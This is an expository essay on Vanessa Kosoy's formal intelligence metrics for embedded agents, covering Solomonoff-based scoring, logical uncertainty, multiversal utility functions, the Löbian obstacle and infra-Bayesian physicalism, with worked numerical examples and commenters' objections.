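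Suppose only two hypotheses exist, the 10-bit one that breaks $N$ after one step and the 12-bit one that never breaks it. A daring program has a value of 1 under the 10-bit hypothesis and 0.4 under the 12-bit one. A steady program has values of 0.2 and 0.8, respectively.

| Program | $t=1$ | $t=10$ | $t=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daring | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Steady | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The steady program leads once $t$ is above about 7.5, so whoever chooses the confidence time can determine the ranking.

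Kosoy's solution to the ontology problem is to apply the utility function to the universe as $N$ describes it. To address degeneracy, she proposes a variant in which the machine has a storage device containing a formula for the utility function. The innate model leaves the contents of the device open, so a program has to read its goal before it can pursue it. A program that always prints zeros then does well only when printing zeros happens to serve its goal. Simple goals get more weight because longer formulas need longer hypotheses.

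Kosoy acknowledges that the score, like Legg and Hutter's, is uncomputable, so the verifiability problem remains. In 2013 she suggested replacing the Solomonoff prior with the closest prior that allows efficient learning, but she wasn't convinced this was the right approach.

### Open problems

Kosoy conjectures that $t$ has a critical value. An agent with too little trust in its hardware can't deduce anything, but one that trusts it for long enough can use what it knows to learn more, including about the hardware itself. She expects the score to change abruptly where such learning becomes possible. Setting $t$ to this value would remove the arbitrary choice, but she doesn't prove that the value exists.

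Taken literally, the conjecture is false for any single program. Only the weights in the formula depend on $t$, and each factor $1-e^{-t(H)/t}$ changes smoothly, with a slope never steeper than $0.37/t$, however long $H$ agrees with $N$. Since the values of $2^{-L(H)}$ have a finite sum, the weighted slopes do too. The same reasoning applies to the higher derivatives, so the program's score has no kink or jump at any positive $t$. The best score among several programs can have a kink, as it does at 7.5 in the example, but only where one program overtakes another, which may happen at many values of $t$. A critical value in Kosoy's sense could still exist for the best score among programs of unlimited length.

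Commenters on *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* disputed at length whether the logical probabilities converge as $D$ grows. One argued that they don't, using the example of a statement X that the system can neither prove nor refute and that currently has probability 1/2. For any new statement Y, the combination "Y", "if Y then X" and "not X" is a contradiction. Excluding it removes a quarter of the results in which X is false, which raises the probability of X to about 0.57. There are infinitely many such Y, so the probability should keep jumping. Kosoy replied that symmetry can prevent this. If no axiom mentions X, each contradiction that counts against "not X" has a counterpart against X, so the probability stays at about 1/2. Neither proved a general result, and Kosoy said she could neither prove nor disprove convergence. Another commenter described a different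 procedure that always converges. It adds statements one at a time and repairs each contradiction by reversing the latest statement involved.

Kosoy's main reply, which is a good one, is that convergence doesn't matter as long as the utility function is computable. The limit matters only for the program that a universe contains, since the calculation for any other program stops at a finite depth. If a computation can determine each digit of the utility, the system can eventually prove what that digit is, so the estimates approach the true value.

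The choice of formal system is also a problem, because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own soundness. An agent reasoning inside such a system may therefore be unable to use its full power. Kosoy agreed that the problem of an agent trusting its own reasoning thus returns as the problem of choosing the system.

Kosoy found no simple description of the best program, so nobody can test the score by studying its highest-ranked agent, as theorists do with AIXI. A best program of limited length exists, as in Orseau and Ring's framework, but a general formula for ideal reasoning can't describe it because its quality depends on how long its calculations take and on their side effects, such as heat.

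The solution to the anvil problem depends on the innate model $N$. If $N$ describes a machine that nothing can destroy, an agent that discovers its own mortality has no defined preferences about what happens after it is destroyed. Kosoy says it might conclude that the machine's "ghost" carries on and behaves randomly. She therefore recommends that $N$ allow for the machine's destruction.

The innate model also makes the score only partly updateless, because trusting $N$ for a time $t$ amounts to having already observed something. All else being equal, the best program pays in a counterfactual mugging if the agent exists whichever way the coin lands. The program needn't pay if the other outcome is a universe without the agent, because $N$ assumes that the agent exists. Kosoy published a revised score about two weeks later.

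## Scores averaged over many universes

The February 2014 score gave more weight to universes that followed the innate model $N$, the built-in description of the agent's hardware. By March 2014 Kosoy thought it was a mistake to treat $N$ as evidence about the world. The right confidence time $t$ was hard to determine, and trusting $N$ made the score only partly updateless. As a result, the score mishandled counterfactual muggings and trades in which the other party was in a universe without the agent's machine.

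Trusting $N$ could also backfire, because an agent that discovers even a small violation of $N$ at a very early time has no more reason to trust its own mind than a Boltzmann brain has. This could happen, for example, if $N$ describes a human brain at the level of particle physics and the agent finds out that it is a computer simulation of molecules.

### An ideal universe and a physical one

The March score uses two universes. In the ideal universe, the machine obeys $N$ forever and nothing can break it. In the physical universe, the machine may fail, exist in several copies or not exist at all. Utility depends on what happens in the physical universe. If a program $T$ produces the ideal universe $X_T$ and a program $D$ produces the physical universe $Y_D$, the score of an agent's program $q$ is

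$$I_U(q)=\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\,\mathbb{E}_L[\,U(Y_D)\mid Q(X_T)=q\,]\,\big]\;\Big|\;N\Big]$$

The formula draws $D$ from the ordinary Solomonoff prior and $T$ from the same prior restricted to programs whose universes obey $N$. As before, $Q$ reads the agent's program from a universe, and $U$ is a utility between 0 and 1. $\mathbb{E}_L$ is the expected value under logical uncertainty.

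Only logic connects the two universes. For example, $T$ might describe a programmer working out which code to load. If a programmer in the physical universe works it out in the same way, then "the ideal machine contains $q$" implies that the physical robot runs $q$. An anvil can still crush that robot, and the utility will reflect the damage.

The confidence time is no longer needed. A physical machine that violates $N$ is an imperfect copy of the ideal one, so an agent that finds a violation can keep trusting its own reasoning.

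Suppose there are two physical universes, each with a weight of 1/2. In the first, a predictor pays \$10,000 if $q$ would pay \$100 when asked, although no copy of $q$ exists there. In the second, someone asks $q$ to pay the \$100. Adding 100 to each outcome in dollars and dividing by 10,100 gives utilities between 0 and 1.

| Program | Universe with the predictor | Universe with the request | Score |
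|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refuses | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The program that pays scores about 50 times as much as the one that refuses. If the first universe had no weight because it lacks the machine, the program that refuses would score 0.0099 and the one that pays would score 0.

The table assumes that the predictor's behavior can be proved from the statement "the ideal machine contains $q$". Without such a proof, both programs get the same value in the first universe, and the program that refuses scores about 0.005 higher overall. Kosoy's formula doesn't guarantee that the proof exists.

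### Weighing proofs

Kosoy also changed the treatment of logical uncertainty. The February method tossed coins to label statements true or false, whereas the March method, which she adapted from another forum author, generates random proofs. Write the utility in binary, and let $d_k$ be its $k$th digit. Now toss coins to produce a proof, and discard it unless it proves one of two statements:

- If the ideal machine contains $q$, then $d_k=1$.
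- If the ideal machine contains $q$, then $d_k=0$.

The probability that $d_k=1$ is the chance that a remaining proof proves the first statement. A proof of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter proofs count more.

Suppose the ideal machine contains a program other than $q$. Both statements are then true, because a false condition implies anything, and each has an indirect proof that starts by showing that the machine doesn't contain $q$. Suppose also that each of these proofs takes 50 bits and that there is a direct proof that $q$ leads to $d_k=1$.

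| Length of the direct proof | Probability that $d_k=1$ |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 0.999 |
| 50 bits | 0.667 |
| 60 bits | 0.500 |

Like the February method, the new method requires a program's consequences to be easier to prove than its absence, but the value now moves gradually towards 1/2 when they are not. Kosoy wanted a way of encoding proofs so that their lengths, like program lengths, would differ by at most a constant between encodings. But a constant of ten bits can lower the probability from 0.999 to 0.667 if it is added to the direct proof and not to the roundabout ones.

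### Goals for every universe

In a generic version of the score, the agent reads its goal from a storage device. The formula replaces $U$ with a program $u$ stored in the ideal machine's device. Suppose the device contains one goal with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. A program built for the first goal might earn 0.95 when the device contains that goal and 0.1 otherwise, for an average score of 0.67. A program that reads the device and earns 0.8 with either goal would score higher.

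Kosoy calls such a program a "proto-agent". Under UDT, an agent should choose for all its copies together, but a proto-agent doesn't know which copies share its goal until it has read the device. She hoped to use the same formalism for agents that don't know their own utility functions.

Both versions need a utility function that applies to every possible universe. In February, Kosoy had applied the utility function to the universe as $N$ described it. That no longer works, because a physical universe needn't resemble $N$. She outlined a solution in March and gave a fuller account in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, which represents universes as infinite sequences of bits. *The Role of Physics in UDT* (Squark, 2015) builds on this work to show how discovering a theory of physics lets an agent approximate its decision theory.

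Kosoy's example is an agent in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells are alive or dead. The agent wants as many gliders as possible in the region it can influence. To extend this goal to other universes, fix a rule that translates any bit sequence into a history of cells, whether or not the cells obey the Game of Life. Then count gliders among the cells that obey it and subtract a penalty for those that don't:

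$$U(x)=\sum_t\gamma^t\,(g_t-c\,v_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the number of gliders at time $t$, $v_t$ is the number of cells that break the rules, $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $c$ is a positive constant. The intelligence score also requires scaling the result to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose one universe has 3 gliders at a certain step and no violations, and another has 8 gliders and 100 violations. With $c=0.1$, the first universe scores higher at that step, 3 to −2. With $c=0.01$, the second scores higher, 7 to 3. The original goal doesn't cover violations, so the designer has to choose $c$. Kosoy's March outline also allowed a penalty of zero, or one based on the length of the boundary between lawful and unlawful cells.

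Because the penalty is a separate term, the agent doesn't treat the laws of the Game of Life as certain. It may strongly prefer a universe where they hold, but it can still plan for one where they fail.

### The choice of translation

Kosoy argues that the rule for translating bits into cells, which seems to be another arbitrary choice, matters little. Adding a converter to any program that produces a history under one translation gives a program that produces the same history under another. Changing the translation is therefore equivalent to changing the universes' weights by a factor of at most about $2^K$, where $K$ is the converter's length.

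A commenter on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* pointed out that this factor is harmless in prediction, where it causes at most $K$ errors that the data then correct, but that no data can correct a utility function. A strange translation might make gliders appear only in universes with some silly property, and the agent would then pursue that property. Kosoy replied that the translation has to be one-to-one, so it can't create or destroy information, and that some programs will produce gliders under any translation. She added that the factor is about as large as the one between reference machines, and is negligible for agents with plenty of evidence.

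The commenter has the better argument. A one-to-one translation can still be very complicated, and if the converter takes 1,000 bits, a bound with a factor of $2^{1000}$ guarantees almost nothing. The bound does rule out the worst cases when the converter is short.

Another question was how the agent would recognise a Game of Life running as software on an ordinary computer, where the bits of the universe describe electrons rather than cells. Kosoy answers that a bit sequence has no fixed relation to physics. One program might simulate the physics and print the positions of particles, while a longer one simulates the same physics and prints only the cells of the game. The gliders in the longer program's output count toward the sum, but with a lower weight.

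An agent of this kind therefore cares about anything that a short program can decode into what it values. If the agent's goal is based on human concepts, Kosoy thinks this would include both biological people and simulated brains. She compares this to the novelist Greg Egan's "dust theory", in which a mind can exist in any scattered pattern that some decoding turns into a mind.

### Distant times

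The same reasoning changes how much the future counts. Any universe also appears in the sum with its first $t$ steps removed, and the description of this shortened copy is roughly $K(t)$ bits longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, step 1,000 has a direct weight of about $10^{-46}$. But if specifying "start at step 1,000" takes 20 bits, the shortened copy gives that step about a millionth of the first step's weight. Kosoy concludes that an agent with a steep discount would still care a lot about the distant future.

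Times that are easy to describe then count for more than others. Step $10^{100}$ has a short description, while a typical step of about that size takes more than 300 bits to describe. A commenter saw no reason to care more about the first step than the second. Kosoy replied that without some penalty for remote places, Boltzmann brains would dominate the total. The commenter agreed that some penalty was necessary but asked why it should be this one.

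Kosoy's best answer was that only the product of weight and utility matters. A universe with weight 1/4 and utility 0.8 adds 0.2 to the total, and so does one with weight 1/2 and utility 0.4. Changing the reference machine is therefore equivalent to changing the goal. This removes the need for a single correct prior over physical universes, but a score for a given goal has no definite value until someone also specifies the machine.

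Kosoy also restricts the agent's goal by requiring its utility function to be upper semicontinuous, which means that utility can't drop suddenly at the limit of a sequence of histories. This rules out a utility function that gives 1 if the agent ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. Histories in which it first presses the button at step 10, 100, 1,000 and so on converge to the history in which it never presses it, where utility drops from 1 to 0. Every computable utility function meets the condition. She claims that the requirement solves the problem of agents that put off a task forever, but leaves out the proof.

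### Snarks

The prior over ideal universes is harder to treat as part of the goal, because it affects where in the physical universes the agent appears. Kosoy illustrated the danger with imaginary creatures called Snarks, which produce enormous utility when they see a robot whose code is all zeros, but eat any other robot and produce an enormous loss. If the prior strongly favours a universe with Snarks, the all-zero code gets the top score, although it does nothing intelligent.

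Snarks can't react to the code of an agent outside their world, but a bad prior can still make AIXI follow a foolish policy, as Leike and Hutter showed with their dogmatic prior. A year earlier, Kosoy had thought AIXI was free of this problem because it has unlimited computing power and its code has no side effects.

Her repair divides the hardware into two machines, a "child" and an "adult". The child receives the same inputs as the adult and can watch what the adult does, but has no outputs of its own. It writes a program into a template memory. At a time the human operator chooses, the hardware copies this program into the adult, which then acts on the world. Kosoy suggests giving the adult a demonstration program in the meantime, so the child has something to learn from.

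The new metric scores programs for the child:

$$I(q)=\mathbb{E}_{H_X}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{H_Y}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_L[\,U(Y,u_X)\mid Q(X,t_X)=Q^*(X;q)\,]\,\big]\;\Big|\;N\Big]$$

The program $H_X$ produces the ideal universe $X$, and $H_Y$ produces the physical universe $Y$. The goal $u_X$ and the reference machine for $H_Y$ both come from the ideal machine's storage. $Q(X,t_X)$ is the content of the template memory at time $t_X$, when childhood ends. $Q^*(X;q)$ is what program $q$ would have written there, given the inputs the child receives in $X$.

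The condition requires these two contents to be equal. It doesn't require the child to have run $q$, so no creature can reward $q$ for how its code looks. Suppose the prior gives Snarks a probability of 0.9, and utility is 1 if they like the robot and 0 if they eat it.

| Metric | Program | With Snarks | Without Snarks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March version | All zeros | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
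| March version | Learner | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Child and adult | Child that always writes zeros | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Child and adult | Child that first looks for Snarks | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The last child writes zeros if it has seen Snarks and otherwise writes the learner. It ranks above the child that always writes zeros as long as the prior gives the other universe any weight, however small.

This works only if the child can find out about the Snarks before childhood ends. Otherwise both universes look the same to the child, and the result again depends on the prior. The child is also a Cartesian agent, because the metric leaves out the side effects of the child's computation and the chance that something might damage it. The anvil problem therefore applies again throughout childhood.

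Kosoy wanted a theorem showing that the new metric depends only weakly on the reference machine, but she didn't prove one. The case of hidden Snarks suggests that such a theorem would need an assumption about what the child can observe. She also noticed that the method for weighing proofs can be biased in the same way as the prior. To fix this, she proposed a third, earlier stage, the "fetus", which receives no outside information and learns only mathematics.

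### Trusting one's own proofs

An agent that rewrites itself has to trust its successors' proofs. Since its formal system can't prove its own soundness, the agent can approve only successors with weaker systems. After enough rewrites, the system is too weak to justify further changes. An agent that runs into this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, might get a low score for refusing useful improvements.

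Benja Fallenstein's solution, parametric polymorphism, adds an unspecified number $\kappa$ to the system. Fallenstein's agent has to prove that its actions are safe for $\kappa$ steps. Since it can't prove any upper limit on $\kappa$, its actions have to be safe indefinitely. In Kosoy's adaptation, $\kappa$ doesn't stand for time. It measures how far the system $S$ trusts itself, through the rule

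$$\kappa>0\;\Rightarrow\;\text{for every } n:\;\big(S\text{ proves }\varphi(n)\;\Rightarrow\;\varphi(n)\text{ with }\kappa-1\text{ in place of }\kappa\big)$$

Each use of trust lowers $\kappa$ by one, and the rule no longer applies when $\kappa$ is 0. This limited form of trust has a consistent interpretation for every value of $\kappa$, whereas full trust would lead to a contradiction.

The agent can ask an oracle whether $\kappa$ is greater than any given number, and the oracle always says yes. The agent may take an action once it has proved that the action achieves its goal if $\kappa>n$, for some $n$ that the oracle has confirmed. It can then build a successor as follows:

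1. The successor's goal has $\kappa+1$ wherever the agent's goal has $\kappa$.
2. The successor acts only if it proves that its action achieves this shifted goal, and otherwise takes a harmless default action.
3. By the rule above, the agent can trust any such proof once it lowers $\kappa$ by one.
4. That turns $\kappa+1$ back into $\kappa$, which gives the agent's own goal.

The successor can do the same for its own successor, so the chain never has to end. But the agent believes the chain must end, because it takes $\kappa$ to be finite and expects the oracle to return "no" eventually. Kosoy tried to correct this belief by replacing $\kappa$ with infinite ordinals, but later marked the attempt as wrong because her proof subtracts 1, and some infinite ordinals have no immediate predecessor.

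A commenter suspected that these agents could put off a task forever, and Kosoy agreed. She argued that the problem disappears for goals whose failure always shows up after finitely many steps. "Never open the door" is such a goal, but "press the button eventually" isn't. She also wrote that combining this method with the intelligence metric raised questions she didn't fully understand.

### Missing calculations and missing readers

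One reader asked Kosoy to calculate the score of a fully specified device, such as a thermostat or a circuit that adds 32-bit numbers. She replied that this would be very complicated. The calculation involves the uncomputable Solomonoff prior and logical probabilities whose correct definition may not be settled. She considered demonstrating the idea with a simpler, computable set of universes, but none of these posts gives a score for any device. It is therefore unclear whether the metric would rank ordinary programs sensibly. Legg and Veness could at least check this for AIQ.

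Readers also found the posts hard to follow. The forum author whose work on logic Kosoy had used put off reading the March post for days, and compared reading it to memorising an alphabet's worth of abbreviations. Another reader suggested posting only accessible summaries on the forum and putting the details elsewhere. Because the posts were hard to read, few people checked the formalism. When one commenter went through the work on self-trust in detail and asked for an example, Kosoy found that she had left out part of a condition in her proof.

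### Should agents reason about a multiverse?

The physicist Max Tegmark proposed that every mathematical structure exists as a universe, and he calls the collection of these universes the level IV multiverse. Kosoy's sum over bit sequences is a computable version of this multiverse. The formula is the same if only one of the universes is real and the others are just possibilities. The difference matters once an agent knows which universe it is in. In the example with the predictor, a program that is asked to pay knows that it is in the second universe. Paying costs \$100 and helps only in the first universe, which may not exist.

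Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on embedded agents and missing probability, sees no direct reason to believe in a mathematical multiverse. He suspects that people who believe in one are confusing a tool for thinking with the world itself. Agents consider many possible universes because this helps them succeed in the actual one. Even if the multiverse exists, he doubts that a practical agent could reason about it or have preferences over it. Agents that did so should lose to competitors that care only about their own universe.

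The last point is a prediction about which agents will survive. It doesn't show that caring about other universes is a mistake, because an agent can reasonably value something that lowers its chances in competition. Wyeth's doubt about the multiverse itself is more serious, though a commenter disputed it at length.

The commenter's main argument was that the whole collection of universes is simpler than almost any single universe in it, because a short program can run all programs in turn. Wyeth replied that we would still have to say which universe is ours. If our universe has a 400-bit program, picking it out of the collection also takes about 400 bits, so the total description is no shorter. He added that the argument is circular, since the commenter measured simplicity by the length of programs and then concluded that reality consists of programs. The commenter answered that any definition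 of simplicity will favour such collections unless it explicitly penalises size, and Wyeth accepted that a collection can be simpler than its members.

The commenter also asked why the constants of physics seem so well suited to life if only one universe exists. Wyeth questioned how anyone could know that other constants would rule out life, and suggested that a deeper theory might leave no constants free to vary. He put the probability that some such multiverse is real at about 33 per cent. He was also fairly confident that a superintelligence would recognise that taking the idea seriously is a mistake. The commenter couldn't see what argument it would use, and Wyeth said the discussion had begun to shift his intuitions.

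In the comments on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, a reader made the opposite complaint, that Kosoy's multiverse is too small because it leaves out uncomputable universes. Suppose we found an alien device that seemed to correctly report whether any program halts. Kosoy would conclude only that the device follows some powerful formal theory. The reader pointed out that any such theory leaves some questions unanswered, while the device always answers. Kosoy replied that if a computable test can single out one infinite sequence, that sequence must itself be computable. So no such test could confirm an uncomputable universe. But an untestable universe could still exist, and the reader didn't want to build an agent with a fixed assumption that it doesn't.

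Wyeth has another objection to updateless agents, which doesn't depend on the multiverse. An agent that always acts on its prior may repeat a mistake in the prior forever. If the prior also covers mathematics, the agent may follow a bad strategy permanently because it was once wrong about a calculation.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the definition of agency

Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she later renamed formal computational realism, keeps the aim of scoring an agent that has no special place in its world, but replaces much of the mathematics.

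| Part of the 2014 metrics | Later replacement |
|---|---|
| One Solomonoff prior | Sets of probability distributions, judged by the worst case |
| Utility based on a universe's bits | Utility based on which computations the universe runs and what they output |
| An ideal machine linked to physical copies by proofs | The agent's own source code, wherever the universe runs it |
| A child that writes the adult's program | A learner that writes the program for a separate controller |

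A hypothesis in this theory has two parts, beliefs about the results of computations and beliefs about which computations the universe runs. Kosoy considers a physical theory meaningless without the first part. A construction called the bridge transform uses how the physical state depends on the results of computations to determine which ones are running. In the example with the predictor, the first universe contains no robot that runs $q$, but the predictor has to compute what $q$ would do. If it does so by running the agent's code, that computation counts as an instance of the agent. The hypothesis now includes the logical link that the March score assumed.

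The original theory implied a monotonicity principle, under which running an additional computation could never make things worse. Kosoy called this highly counterintuitive for humans, since people want some things not to happen. She later proposed a version of the theory without this principle.

The theory also measures intelligence on a different scale. The 2014 metrics scored a program by its expected utility. Under the later definition, an agent's intelligence is minus the logarithm of the probability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well as the agent. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the agent's intelligence is 10 bits. Calculating this score requires the agent's source code, though the agent itself doesn't need access to it.

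The definition of agency extends this to agents whose goals are unknown. Every policy is perfect for some goal, so a search for the best-fitting goal would count everything as an agent. Kosoy therefore subtracts the length of the goal's description from the intelligence score. If simpler policies are more likely to be drawn, a random draw produces a given 500-bit policy with a probability of about $2^{-500}$, so its intelligence relative to the goal of acting exactly as it does is about 500 bits. Describing that goal also takes about 500 bits, so the difference is about zero. If a policy does so well at a 300-bit goal that only one random policy in $2^{2000}$ matches it, the difference is 1,700 bits, and treating it as an agent with that goal explains much of its behavior.

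Kosoy returns to the idea of childhood in later notes on learning. A learner runs simulations on a universal computer and writes a program for the controller, which then deals with the outside world. Like the "fetus", the learner gets no outside observations and studies only mathematics. Kosoy again ignores the side effects of the learner's computations, and justifies this with Yudkowsky's principle that a fair decision problem depends on an agent's decisions and not on how it makes them. This principle would exclude Snarks.

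In 2014, Kosoy wanted an agent to find the right model of its universe whatever prior it started with. She gives up that hope in these notes, saying that traps make learning about the physical universe impossible in general. She now requires the agent only to learn about computable mathematics and then plan well according to its prior about physics, so that prior needs its own justification.

Learning about mathematics addresses Wyeth's worry about permanent errors. Suppose a digit of $\pi$ replaces the coin in a repeated counterfactual mugging. Kosoy expects the agent to learn the digit's value and stop paying if every round uses the same digit, but to keep paying if every round uses a new one. She leaves the exact conditions for this behaviour to further research.
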